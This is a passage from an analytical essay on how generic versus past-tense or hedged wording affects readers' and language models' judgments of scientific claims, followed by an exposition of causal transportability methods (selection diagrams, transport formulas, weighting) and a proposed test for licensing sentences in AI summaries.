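|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

Experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, but there were only 39 of them.

Changing a generic sentence to the past tense lowered psychologists' generalizability ratings by 0.49 points more than laypeople's. Calculated from the published averages, the drops were roughly 0.25 points for laypeople, 0.5 for biomedical researchers and 0.75 for psychologists. The two models rated both wordings about the same.

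Peters and colleagues conclude that laypeople read generics more broadly than psychologists do, but the 0.32-point gap they report is probably too large. They report the same gap for all three wordings (generic, hedged and past tense) combined, and the two figures should differ because psychologists lowered their ratings for the hedged and past-tense versions more than laypeople did. The figure for generics is most likely also an average over all three wordings. If so, the gap between laypeople and psychologists was only about 0.1 points for generics, compared with 0.3 for hedged claims and 0.6 for past-tense claims. The corresponding gaps between laypeople and biomedical researchers were about 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6.

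Laypeople and specialists appear to disagree most about how broadly to interpret claims in the past tense, which is supposed to be the cautious wording. A specialist who writes "reduced" to limit a claim to the sample can't count on lay readers to notice.

In the ratings, psychologists and biomedical researchers distinguished generics from their past-tense versions more sharply than laypeople did. This weakens one defence of broad claims in journals, that colleagues supply the missing limits themselves. If they did so automatically, they would read the two versions in much the same way. Peters and colleagues attribute the sharper distinction to "epistemic vigilance", meaning that specialists watch for overreach in their own field. A simpler explanation may be enough for psychologists, who have learned from journals that the past tense describes a sample.

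Specialists' prior beliefs about the findings could also have affected their ratings. Psychologists gave generics about psychology a mean generalizability rating of 3.01, compared with 3.34 for biomedical ones, perhaps because so many psychological results have failed to replicate. The survey didn't measure how familiar people were with each finding.

### Why "might" and "the study suggests" fare differently

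At the end, participants chose the best way to report a statistically significant result with a medium-sized effect. The options were that a treatment "is" effective, that "this study suggests" it is, that it "might be", or that it "was". The table leaves out 87 people who made no choice and the 3% of the remaining participants who picked more than one wording.

| Group | "is" | "this study suggests" | "might be" | "was" |
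|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6% | 64% | 12% | 16% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 52% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4% | 56% | 0% | 40% |

People disliked "might" because it conveys so little. A treatment "might" work whether a trial succeeded, failed or never took place, and one respondent said the claim "doesn't need any study at all". "The study suggests" also lowers certainty, but readers learn from it that a single study found a result. Some respondents still objected that "suggests" could make a solid result sound statistically doubtful.

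People favoured "the study suggests" even though hedged claims got lower credibility ratings. Peters and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to the "might" sentences, which made up a third of the hedged versions, but they don't report separate ratings for the two hedges. If "the study suggests" had no effect on credibility, "might" would have had to lower it by about 0.4 points to produce the average drop of 0.14. That is possible, but it would be larger than any other effect of wording on credibility in the survey.

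These responses may not conflict, since a reader can think cautious wording is the honest way to report one study and also find the claim less convincing because of it. A careful writer should want roughly that response to a single study.

"The study suggests that statins reduce cardiovascular events" still makes a generic claim, so a reader can't tell from it which patients or doses the researchers studied.

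### Conflicting evidence on the past tense

*How scientists communicate* (DeJesus, 2020) describes three experiments on readers by the team that conducted the 2019 study of generics in psychology journals. The participants were 1,578 online participants and students. They judged findings more important when the summary was a generic, such as "People with dysphoria are less sensitive to positive information in the environment". The specific version began "Some people with dysphoria were less sensitive" and ended "under certain circumstances". Because it added "some" and a closing qualifier as well as changing the tense, a difference in how readers judged the two versions can't be attributed to tense.

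In *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, Clelland and Haigh (2025) took 18 real health headlines, such as "Stroke Patients Recover Arm Use With Virtual Reality", and made two new versions of each. One changed only the tense, to the past, and the other only added the word "some". Each of 101 adults saw six headlines in each of the three forms. The table gives their mean answers to three of the four questions.

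| Headline | Importance (0–7) | Likelihood of extending to people from diverse backgrounds (0–7) | Share of the group who would benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 5.43 | 4.84 | 54.2% |
| Past tense | 5.54 | 4.86 | 55.0% |
| With "some" | 5.27 | 4.72 | 50.0% |

The past tense made no significant difference to any answer. Adding "some" lowered readers' ratings of importance and their estimates of the study's size and the share of people who would benefit. Its effect on the diversity question was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

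The generic headlines also had a much weaker effect than the generic statements about invented animals in Cimpian and colleagues' experiments. Readers of the headlines expected only about half of patients to benefit, presumably because they know that treatments often fail.

Clelland and Haigh's null result conflicts with the survey's finding that the past tense narrows a claim. Chance probably does not explain the conflict, because their margin of error makes it unlikely that the past tense lowered the share of people expected to benefit by more than about 1.5 percentage points.

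Peters and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because they included experts. The figures by group support this, since experts account for much of the survey's average effect, though laypeople's ratings seem to have fallen slightly too.

The questions probably explain some of the remaining difference. The survey's scale began at "only to the people studied", an option that fits a past-tense sentence well and from which readers are reminded that there was a sample. Clelland and Haigh asked what percentage of stroke patients would recover arm use. A reader could understand "recovered" as a report about the patients in the study and still reasonably expect similar results in other patients.

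Another explanation, from Clelland and Haigh, is that readers notice tense only when they can compare two versions directly. In four of the earlier experiments by DeJesus and colleagues, generic and past-tense summaries seemed equally important to participants. A difference returned when participants had to choose between two versions of the same summary. That may explain the mixed results within the earlier work, but it doesn't explain the conflict with the 2026 survey, which also showed each person only one version of each conclusion.

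The past tense is therefore a weak safeguard for lay readers. Callanan, one of DeJesus's co-authors, told UC Santa Cruz that researchers should consider using it to signal that a finding is limited to the study, and Peters and Chin-Yee proposed it as a rule for AI summaries. Peters and colleagues concede in the newer paper that it may work less well than people often assume. Clelland and Haigh recommend stating explicitly that a claim is not universal. But the phrase "some patients" lowered the expected share by only four points, and it doesn't specify which patients.

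Readers may also forget the word "some". In *Remembering Generalizations* (2026), 1,189 adults heard statements about an invented social group, the Zarpies, and tried to recall them immediately, a week later or both. People misremembered statements about "some", "most" and "all" Zarpies as generics (statements about "Zarpies" with no quantifier) more often than they misremembered generics as quantified statements. The bias was no stronger after a week, and people who had forgotten the quantifier in the first test never recalled it in the second (0 of 615 cases). The researchers infer that people mostly store the generic when they first hear the sentence.

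In the same data, people made no errors a week later in any of the 3,579 cases they had first recalled correctly. That is surprisingly consistent for human memory, so the explanation needs confirming. The experiment also doesn't establish that people would forget a concrete limit, such as "in children aged 10 to 17".

### What the models' answers show

Peters and colleagues suggest that models may overuse generics in summaries because they rate generics as too credible, but their results give little support to this. ChatGPT-5's credibility ratings were about a point higher than laypeople's for both generics and the past tense. If a model rates both wordings as equally credible, credibility doesn't explain why it would change one into the other.

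High ratings are not necessarily mistakes, either. DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing related research or an established consensus. Many trials support the claim "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", so a reader who knows about them should rate it as more credible than one who sees only the sentence. The survey didn't ask raters to distinguish between whether a claim is faithful to its source and whether the evidence supports it.

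The question about wording is closer to what a model does when it writes. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 26 of 50 responses (52%) and "this study suggests" in the other 24, so it showed no clear preference between the two, but it chose the generic far more often than people did. It sometimes justified the generic as the wording "easiest for non-expert audiences to interpret and use".

DeepSeek chose the generic wording in only two of 50 responses, yet an earlier DeepSeek model often broadened the claims of medical abstracts in the 2025 experiment. The versions differ, but the contrast suggests that a model's survey answers may not predict how it writes. Training could also teach a model to write the confident prose that human raters reward, regardless of how it answers questions about wording.

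*Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (2025) studied 2,873 generic and quantified sentences in their original contexts. It used a measure based on surprisal, which is how unexpected a piece of text is to a model, rather than asking models for opinions. Generics depended more on context for their meaning than sentences with words like "some" or "all" did, and about 20% of the generics expressed only weak generalizations. The 2026 survey presented its sentences without context, so people and models could not use the surrounding text to judge how strong a claim was meant to be.

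Its 18 sentences are also a small and uneven sample. One of them, "Parental phubbing happens when parents ignore their children due to excessive smartphone use", is closer to a definition than a finding. Another concerns a vaccine for children aged 2 to 71 months, so it's unclear what a rating of "all people" would mean. None of the rewordings removed a dose, a comparison group or a time limit.

### From ratings to decisions

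A difference of a third of a point on a rating scale doesn't show whether anyone would take a drug because of a generic claim. Clelland and Haigh call this the most important question their study leaves open.

Outside research communication, tense can affect real choices. In an experiment described by University of Toronto Scarborough, people gave about 38% of their winnings to a charity when the proposal was in the present tense and 28% when it was in the past or future. The researchers then donated the money. Packard, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *How Verb Tense Shapes Persuasion*, combined eight studies, including an analysis of more than 500,000 online reviews, and concluded that the present tense can make a message more persuasive. Charity appeals and restaurant reviews differ greatly from trial results, though, and the 2026 survey found almost no effect of tense on how likely people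 were to act on a finding.

A 2001 study by Barry and colleagues, cited by Yun and colleagues, found that the information in an abstract alone was enough to change most clinicians' decisions about care. Leaving out a limit on a finding could therefore be serious, but the study concerns the information as a whole, not the effect of one wording over another.

AI summaries can also influence people who say they distrust them. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw AI summaries alongside user reviews and generally said they trusted the reviews more, but the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as they ranked it as such. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) compared summaries that stressed benefits with ones that stressed harms, and some participants who had seen a summary said they hadn't noticed it. A general warning to be sceptical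 of AI may therefore do little for readers who are already sceptical or who don't realize the text came from a model.

Studies of comprehension have not separated the effect of a claim's scope from other factors. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original or AI-simplified texts and then answer multiple-choice questions. Readers of the simplified texts rated them easier by 0.33 points on a five-point scale. Removing qualifications can make a text easier to read, so these ratings are not evidence that readers understood the limits of its claims. *ReLay* (2026) tested 50 people on fixed, human-written summaries and on AI summaries that they could discuss with the model. The two conditions differed in author, length and interaction, so the scores can't show how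 omitting a limit affects comprehension.

There appears to be no published experiment in which people read the same AI summary with and without its scope limits and then made a choice or answered questions about who the finding covers. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. One group of parents could read LLaMA 3.3's sentence on dulaglutide, and another could read a version that restores the age range, doses, placebo comparison and 26-week time frame. Researchers could then ask both groups whether the trial supports giving the drug to an eight-year-old and whether it showed that dulaglutide works better than metformin.

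## The formal conditions for carrying a result to another population

In the 2024 review, few of the medical articles with broad claims gave a reason to expect the result to hold in other countries. Researchers in causal inference, the study of how to infer cause and effect from data, have worked out what such a reason must contain. They call an effect transportable if they can compute it for a target population from the study's results, data on the target and stated causal assumptions.

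Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, observe that earlier writing on generalization consists mostly of "threats", or ways it can go wrong. Few researchers had stated the assumptions under which a generalization is valid. Pearl and Bareinboim suspect that this is partly because listing threats makes a researcher look prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism.

### An example with two age groups

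Suppose a trial compares a treatment with no treatment, and the outcome is recovery.

| Age | Recover with treatment | Recover without | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| 60 and over | 32% | 30% | 2 points |

If 70% of the participants are under 60, the average effect in the trial is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 points. If only 30% of the target population is under 60, the average effect there is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 points. The trial's figure of 7.6 is therefore wrong for the target population, even though the trial was done correctly.

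The figure of 4.4 depends on the assumption that people in the target respond to the treatment like trial participants of the same age. It also requires the trial to have included people of every age in the target. Suppose a fifth of the target is over 80, the trial had nobody over 80, and the rest of the target still splits 30 to 70. The rest contributes 0.8 × 4.4 = 3.52 points to the average. Without further assumptions, the effect among the over-80s could be anything from −100 points (all would recover without the treatment and none with it) to +100, so they contribute between −20 and +20 points. The average effect in the target therefore lies between about −16.5 and 23.5 points. A larger trial of the same age groups would not narrow that range.

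Data from the target population might narrow the range. If the treatment is new and 30% of people over 80 currently recover without it, its effect on them must lie between −30 and +70 percentage points, and the overall range shrinks to between −2.5 and 17.5 points. Assuming that the treatment works as well after 80 as it does between 60 and 80 gives a single figure of 3.9 points. That assumption may be a sensible guess, but the trial provides no evidence for it.

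### Notation for interventions

Researchers in causal inference distinguish between observing a treatment and imposing it. P(y|x) is the probability of outcome y among people who received treatment x. P(y|do(x)) is the probability of y if someone gave treatment x to the whole population. The two can differ greatly. If the sickest patients are the ones who seek a drug, recovery among its users may be rare even though the drug works. A randomized trial estimates P(y|do(x)) because chance decides who gets the drug.

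In a causal model, each variable has a rule that sets its value from its causes. The expression do(x) means deleting the rule for the treatment, fixing the treatment at x, and leaving every other rule unchanged.

An asterisk marks the target population, so `P*(z)` is the share of the target with characteristic z, such as an age group. In the standard problem, researchers have experimental results from the study population but can only observe the target. The transport formula combines the two:

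`P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) × P*(z)`

The symbol Σ_z means "sum over every value of z". In the example, the formula gives a recovery rate in the target of 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 32 = 40.4% with treatment and 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 30 = 36% without it, a difference of 4.4 percentage points.

Demographers have made this kind of adjustment, which they call standardization, for over a century. Pearl and Bareinboim showed how to work out when it is valid and what to do when it isn't.

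### Selection diagrams

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In the age example, one arrow runs from treatment to recovery and another from age to recovery. A third runs from age to treatment, because outside the trial older people seek treatment more often.

To turn this into a selection diagram, a researcher adds a node, S, with an arrow to each variable whose mechanism may differ between the study population and the target. In the example, S points to age because the two populations have different age distributions. A researcher who leaves out an arrow from S to recovery assumes that people of the same age who receive the same treatment have the same chance of recovery in both populations.

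Adjusting for a set of variables Z is enough if, once the arrows into the treatment are removed, the outcome is independent of the selection nodes given Z and the treatment. Pearl and Bareinboim call such a set S-admissible. Removing those arrows represents randomization. If people in one city are more eager to seek treatment than people in another, that difference doesn't change what the treatment does to someone randomly assigned to it.

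To check the condition, a researcher traces every path from S to the outcome, whichever way the arrows point, and looks for something that blocks it. Holding a variable fixed blocks a path that runs through it, unless two arrows on the path meet at that variable. Such a variable, called a collider, blocks the path if left alone and opens it if held fixed. For instance, two coin tosses are independent, but someone who knows that at least one landed tails and sees heads on one can infer that the other is tails.

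In the age example, removing the arrow into treatment leaves only the path S → age → recovery. Holding age fixed blocks it, so age is S-admissible. The transport formula then follows in three steps:

1. Split the target by age: `P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P*(y|do(x), z) × P*(z|do(x))`.
2. Treatment can't change anyone's age, so `P*(z|do(x))` is simply `P*(z)`.
3. Age is S-admissible, so the trial's age-specific result `P(y|do(x), z)` can replace the target's.

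If S also pointed directly to recovery, perhaps because the target's hospitals gave worse aftercare, no adjustment for age would block that path.

### Three diagrams and three formulas

Pearl and Bareinboim use three cases to show that the right formula for carrying a result to another population depends on why the populations differ. Each case has a trial in Los Angeles, a target population in New York, and a variable Z whose distribution differs between the two cities. Pearl (2012) compares the same cases in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*.

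| What Z is | How the cities differ | What to do with the Los Angeles result |
|---|---|---|
| Age, a cause of the outcome | In their age distributions | Reweight it by New York's ages |
| Language skill, a proxy for age | In how skill depends on age | Use it unchanged |
| A biological marker that the treatment affects | In how the marker responds to treatment | Reweight it by marker levels among New Yorkers who take the treatment |

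In the language case, neither study recorded age, and language skill itself has no effect on treatment or recovery. New Yorkers are more skilled only because they learn the language younger. The two cities have the same age distribution, so the average effect is the same in both, and adjusting for skill would introduce an error.

Suppose half of each city's population is under 60, so the true effect is 6 points in both. In Los Angeles, 20% of younger and 80% of older people are skilled. The effect is 3.6 points among skilled Angelenos, who are mostly older, and 8.4 among the rest. In New York, 80% of both age groups are skilled. Reweighting by skill gives 0.8 × 3.6 + 0.2 × 8.4, or about 4.6 points, instead of the true 6. The error arises because skill is a collider on the diagram's path S → skill ← age → recovery, so holding skill fixed opens a path that was blocked.

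Suppose instead that skill depends on age in the same way in both cities, but only 30% of New Yorkers are under 60. The true effect in New York is 4.4 points, and the unadjusted result is 6. Reweighting by skill gives 5.4, because skill is only a proxy for age and corrects only part of the difference. Data on treatment, skill and recovery can't distinguish the two cases, because both can produce the same data. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is a causal notion, not a statistical one.

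In the third case, the marker lies on the route from treatment to outcome, and the formula becomes:

`P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) × P*(z|x)`

Suppose a drug prevents heart attacks partly by lowering cholesterol. Among treated patients, 70% of those who reach a low level do well, compared with 40% of the others. In Los Angeles, 80% of treated patients reach a low level, so 64% do well. If only 40% of treated New Yorkers reach it, the figure for New York is 52%. The original formula uses the share of all New Yorkers with low cholesterol, including those who don't take the drug. If that share were 25%, the formula would give 47.5%, which is too low.

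This third formula requires that no hidden factor affects both cholesterol and who takes the drug, or both cholesterol and the outcome. Pearl's 2012 version has P(y|z, x) where the later papers have P(y|do(x), z). The later papers allow hidden factors that affect both who takes the drug and the outcome, and the two expressions differ when such factors exist.

The dulaglutide approval involved a difference of this kind. The same dose produced a lower drug concentration in young patients than in adults, so a selection node would point to concentration. The FDA had a trial in young patients, so it didn't have to calculate how this difference changed the effect on blood sugar. Formulas for markers have rarely been used in practice. In *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2019) knew of no published case with a convincing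 argument that an effect was transportable only by adjusting for something the treatment had changed.

### A case where no formula exists

Sometimes the trial and target data together don't determine the treatment's effect in the target population. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, prove this for a simple diagram in which treatment affects recovery, a hidden trait affects both, and a selection node points to recovery.

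Their proof can be illustrated with two populations, in each of which half the people have a hidden trait. Outside the trial, exactly those people take the treatment. In the study population, patients recover if they have either the treatment or the trait, but not both, so half of each arm of the trial recovers. In the target population, observers find that everyone recovers, treated or not.

At least two rules for who recovers in the target population fit all these facts. Under the first, patients recover if they have both the treatment and the trait, or neither. Outside a trial, the treatment and the trait always go together, so everyone recovers. Under the second, everyone recovers whether or not they have the treatment or the trait. If doctors treat the whole target population, half will recover under the first rule and all under the second. The available data are the same under both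 rules, so no formula can give the right answer from those data in both cases.

The data still narrow the answer. Half of the target population already takes the treatment and recovers, so at least 50% would recover if everyone took it. The two rules give the lowest and highest possible rates, 50% and 100%.

The problem arises only when the hidden trait and the selection node are both present. Researchers could compare treated and untreated people in the target population directly if there were no hidden trait, and the trial result would apply unchanged if there were no selection node.

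Bareinboim and Pearl also give an algorithm that works on any selection diagram. It breaks the effect into parts and checks whether each part is the same in both populations or can be estimated from observations of the target. It either returns a formula or stops at a particular pattern of hidden causes and selection nodes, called an s-hedge. The completeness theorem proves that whenever the algorithm stops at an s-hedge, there is a pair of conflicting models like the two above, so no formula exists.

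The theorem assumes the diagram is correct, so it can't be used to test the diagram. It also covers only analyses that make no assumptions about the shape of the effects. Pearl and Bareinboim describe their results as a worst case, because every variable might change the effect of every other. An analyst who can justify a further assumption, such as that the effects of two causes add together, can sometimes transport a result that the diagram alone would not allow.

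### Weighting and overlap

Many epidemiologists state the same conditions without diagrams, in terms of potential outcomes. A person's potential outcome under a treatment is what would happen if that person received it, whether or not they do. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, list five conditions that together are enough to compute the average potential outcome in people outside a trial:

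- The observed outcome of someone who received a treatment is their potential outcome under it, and being in a trial makes no difference in itself.
- Within the trial, people with the same characteristics have the same average potential outcomes in each treatment group.
- Every kind of participant had some chance of receiving each treatment.
- People with the same characteristics have the same average potential outcomes inside and outside the trial.
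- Every kind of person in the target had some chance of being in the trial.

A well-run randomized trial of a clearly defined treatment should meet the first three conditions. The fourth serves the same purpose as S-admissibility, and Dahabreh and colleagues call it a strong assumption that can't be tested with the usual data. The fifth is overlap, also called positivity of participation.

One way to use these conditions is to weight the trial participants so that they resemble the target population. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (2020) describes the steps. Researchers combine the trial and target data in one dataset and estimate each person's probability, ps, of being in the trial data given their characteristics. Each trial participant's weight is (1 − ps)/ps.

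With 1,000 people from each population in the age example, the people under 60 in the stacked data are 700 participants and 300 people from the target. A younger participant therefore has a ps of 0.7 and a weight of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. An older participant has a ps of 0.3 and a weight of about 2.33. After weighting, the 700 younger participants count as 300 people and the 300 older ones as 700. The average effect is again 4.4 points.

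The method fails for people over 80 because the trial has none to weight. Having only two would also be a problem, because they would have to represent a fifth of the target population.

Dahabreh and colleagues used simulations to measure how weighting affects bias and variance. With about 200 participants drawn from a group of 2,000, the unadjusted trial result was off by 0.77 on average. The better of two weighting methods removed nearly all of this bias, but its variance was about 13 times that of the unadjusted result. Another method fits a model of the outcome in the trial and uses it to predict outcomes in the target population. It was unbiased and slightly less variable than the unadjusted result, but the researchers had given it a model of the correct form. In real data, such a model will also predict outcomes for the over-80s without any sign that it is extrapolating. Doubly robust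 methods combine weighting with an outcome model and need only one of the two underlying models to be correct.

Dahabreh and colleagues also applied the methods to a study of patients with coronary artery disease, of whom 780 agreed to randomization between surgery with medication and medication alone, and 1,319 declined. In the trial, the estimated ten-year risk of death was 3.0 percentage points lower with surgery (95% confidence interval from 8.7 lower to 2.7 higher). The estimates for those who declined ranged from 1.3 to 1.9 points lower, with similarly wide intervals. Dahabreh and colleagues attribute the similar estimates to how alike the two groups were. The intervals are too wide to show whether the benefit was smaller among those who declined.

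A lack of overlap often comes from a trial's entry rules. *A Causal Framework for Making Individualized Treatment Decisions in Oncology* notes that these rules often exclude a substantial portion of the patients seen in clinics. Excluding a group doesn't always prevent a result from being carried over. If a trial enrolled people in only one region, and region has no bearing on the outcome once age and health are known, the analysis can leave region out. Age can rarely be left out this way. The youngest participants in the dulaglutide trial were 10, and reweighting the data from older children can't supply data on eight-year-olds.

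### Why an effect can be stable as a ratio but not as a difference

So far the examples have assumed that people of the same age have the same chance of recovery in both populations. Suppose instead that people in the target recover half as often without treatment as trial participants of the same age, so that 25% of those under 60 and 15% of the others recover. The transport formula predicted that 36% of the target would recover without treatment, but the true figure is now 18%. Age is therefore not S-admissible, and the formula doesn't apply.

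The trial may still be informative if some measure of the effect is the same in both populations. The conclusion about the second population depends on which measure that is.

| What stays the same at each age | Effect under 60 | Effect at 60 and over | Average in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in recovery rates | 10 points | 2 points | 4.4 points |
| Ratio of recovery rates | 5 points | 1 point | 2.2 points |
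| Ratio of non-recovery rates | 15 points | 2.4 points | 6.2 points |

All three rows start from the same trial results, and at most one of them can be right. Huitfeldt and colleagues suggest choosing between them by thinking about how the treatment works. Suppose the drug cures everyone with a certain gene variant and no one else, and that in both the trial and the target population, a fifth of the younger patients who would otherwise stay ill have the variant. In the trial, 50% of younger patients would stay ill without the drug, so it cures a fifth of 50%, or 10 percentage points. In the target, 75% would stay ill, so it cures 15 points. The difference changes, but the ratio of non-recovery rates is 0.8 in both populations.

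The same reasoning gives a different rule for harms. Suppose a drug causes a side effect in 1% of the people who would otherwise escape it. If the usual risk is 1%, the drug roughly doubles it. If the usual risk is 60%, the drug raises it only to 60.4%. The ratio of the escape rate with the drug to the escape rate without it is the same in both cases. Huitfeldt and colleagues therefore tend to favour the ratio of risks for treatments that prevent a bad outcome and the ratio of escape rates for exposures that cause one. They cite the *Cochrane Handbook*, a guide to systematic reviews, which reports evidence that the ratio of risks is the more consistent measure when a treatment aims to prevent a bad outcome.

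The argument assumes that the treatment affects everyone in the same direction, so a drug that cures some people never stops others from recovering. The underlying theory also covers only yes-or-no outcomes.

A difference in risk is sometimes easier to transport than a ratio. Mehrotra, Glymour and colleagues (2019), in *Variable selection for transportability*, imagine a Finnish trial of a programme to prevent cognitive decline and a target population in the United States. A gene variant and high blood pressure both affect the risk of decline, and both differ in frequency between the countries. The programme lowers the risk by 40 percentage points in people with high blood pressure and by 0.1 percentage points in everyone else, whether or not they have the variant. Researchers need data only on blood pressure to transport the difference in risk, but they also need data on the gene to transport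 the ratio or the risk in each group.

Assuming that one effect measure is stable is less demanding than assuming S-admissibility, because researchers need to account only for whatever changes the size of the effect on that scale, not for every cause of the outcome that differs between the populations. Huitfeldt and colleagues illustrate this with a trial in which homeopathy did nothing to prevent heart disease. If unmeasured causes of heart disease differ in another country, researchers have no S-admissible set and, strictly, can't conclude anything from the trial about homeopathy there. With an effect measure, they can at least state plausible conditions under which "no effect" carries over.

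### Cartwright's objection

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright and the economist Angus Deaton object that the knowledge these methods require is rarely available. They accept Pearl and Bareinboim's theorems, but point out that randomized trials are attractive because researchers can estimate an effect without first knowing the causal structure behind it. To carry the result to another population, researchers have to start from "a complete and correct specification of the causal structure", so they lose that advantage. Pearl (2018) quotes the passage at length in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*.

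The objection draws on Cartwright's view of causes. According to *When randomization is not enough*, an article on beta-blocker trials with conflicting results, Cartwright holds that a drug has stable capacities but that its surroundings determine whether they show. Beta-blockers can reduce the heart's demand for oxygen in any setting, but whether this helps patients depends on the surrounding conditions. Someone has to think of each of those conditions to include it as a variable in a selection diagram, and the trial's own results can't be used to identify the ones that are missing.

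Pearl gives two replies. First, the two kinds of knowledge differ. Randomization lets researchers do without knowing why people choose a treatment. To transport a result, they need to know how the populations differ and how the trial recruited its participants, and they partly control recruitment. Second, the theory is complete, so if it shows that an assumption is necessary, no other method can do without that assumption unless it substitutes another. Pearl therefore regards the problem of generalizing as "solved" mathematically.

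The completeness reply works against anyone who proposes to generalize informally instead, because a doctor who relies on judgement to apply a trial to a new group of patients makes the same assumptions without writing them down. But Cartwright's point was that showing knowledge is necessary doesn't make it available. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that a selection diagram requires more knowledge than an ordinary causal diagram of one population, and that researchers may have only part of it.

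Pearl's distinction between the two kinds of knowledge is fair, within limits. "Complete and correct" overstates what the method requires, since the age example needed only the claim that nothing but age makes recovery differ between the populations. But that claim covers every cause of recovery, including unmeasured ones. Huitfeldt and colleagues think such claims are often implausible unless researchers fully understand how people came to be in the study. For most trials, researchers who drew the diagram honestly would probably include a selection node pointing to the outcome.

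Researchers have partial remedies. When it is unclear which variables matter, Mehrotra and colleagues advise adjusting for as many causes of the outcome as possible, rather than for whatever most obviously differs between the populations. In their simulations, adding causes of the outcome made the estimates more accurate, while adding a variable that differed but had no effect on the outcome made them less accurate. Researchers can also weaken the assumptions. *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?*, a review of studies that used these methods, describes a method from Cinelli and Pearl (2021) for cases where only some of the mechanisms match. They replace the missing knowledge with assumptions about how the causes combine, and apply the method to trials of vitamin A and child deaths in Indonesia and Nepal.

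A sensitivity analysis is often more realistic. Researchers calculate how much the answer would change if the populations didn't match. In the original age example, with nobody over 80, suppose the effect at each age could be up to 2 points larger or smaller in the target than in the trial. The average effect in the target would then be between 2.4 and 6.4 points. For the treatment to have no average benefit there, the effects would have to be 4.4 points smaller than in the trial. A doctor who couldn't draw the full diagram may still be able to judge whether a gap that large is likely.

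## Using those conditions to judge a sentence in a summary

Pearl and Bareinboim describe transportability as "a license" to transfer results. A person or program checking an AI summary can ask the same question of a single sentence: what would license it? The check has four steps:

1. Rewrite the sentence as a quantity, with a population, a contrast between treatments, an outcome and a time.
2. Compare each element with the study as the researchers carried it out.
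3. List the differences that could change the quantity.
4. Class the sentence as reported, transported under stated assumptions, or unlicensed.

The first two steps come mainly from GRADE, a widely used system for rating the certainty of medical evidence. The third step simplifies a selection diagram into a list. The three classes in the fourth step, and the rules below for applying them, are a new, untested proposal.

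The first two steps can expose an error that is easy to miss. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of colonoscopy screening with more than 84,000 participants in Norway, Poland and Sweden. It found an 18% lower risk of colorectal cancer, so a summary might report that "colonoscopy cuts the risk by 18%". But the trial compared people who were invited to have a colonoscopy with people who weren't, and in Poland only a third of those invited took part. An analysis of the Norwegian data estimated a 45% reduction for people who had the procedure, though with a higher risk of bias. The summary's sentence has the right population, outcome and number, but the wrong contrast, because 18% is the effect of being invited. That effect is useful to a health minister, but a patient deciding whether to have a colonoscopy needs to know the effect of the procedure itself.

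In the third step, a checker who leaves a difference off the list assumes that it doesn't matter, so a short list is not a cautious one. Mehrotra and colleagues similarly point out that leaving a selection node out of a diagram is a stronger assumption than putting it in.

A sentence is reported if it matches the study on every element. It is transported if some element differs, but the paper or summary states an assumption under which the result would carry over, and no known evidence contradicts that assumption. Any other sentence is unlicensed. It may be true, but the reader has no stated reason to believe it.

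This test checks a sentence against the evidence, unless the sentence is explicitly about the paper. For example, a reader can check "the authors conclude that the drug works in adults" against the paper's text alone.

### Why a narrower claim can still be unlicensed

Narrowing the population in a claim can make the claim false if it describes an average, as most trial results do. Only a claim about every member of a group is sure to stay true for a smaller part of that group. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate by 6 percentage points in adults under 65 and lowers it by 4 points in older adults, and 80% of the trial's participants are under 65. The average effect is 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 4 = 4 points. "The drug helped adults on average" is therefore correct, but narrowing it to "The drug helps older adults" makes it false.

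A chatbot could easily make this mistake when a user asks about an 80-year-old parent and the only relevant trial reports one figure for all adults. The answer would seem more careful than the paper because it would seem more specific.

In a randomized trial, the average effect is a weighted average of the effects in each group, so if the average is positive, at least one group must benefit. In observational data, the overall association can be positive even when no group benefits. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which patients who take a drug recover more often overall, yet the drug harms both younger and older patients. The overall comparison is misleading because age affects both who takes the drug and who recovers.

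A separate result for older adults may also be inconclusive. If they make up a fifth of the participants, the margin of error for their result is about 2.2 (√5) times as wide as for the whole trial, other things being equal. "No significant benefit in older adults" may only mean that the trial had too few of them to detect one.

According to Guyatt and colleagues, true subgroup effects are uncommon, and differences in patients' underlying risk seldom change a treatment's relative effect. It is therefore often reasonable to assume that a drug that benefits adults overall also helps older adults. A summary that makes this assumption should state it, because the claim goes beyond what the trial reported. For instance, the summary could add that the trial did not report older adults separately but that there is no known reason to expect a different relative effect.

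### Why a generic needs a target population

The test can't be applied to a generic claim such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", because the claim doesn't specify a population. Nearly every generic claim passes if the checker reads it as being about the trial participants, and nearly every one fails if the checker reads it as being about everyone alive. The transport formula also requires the make-up of the target population, which a generic claim doesn't provide.

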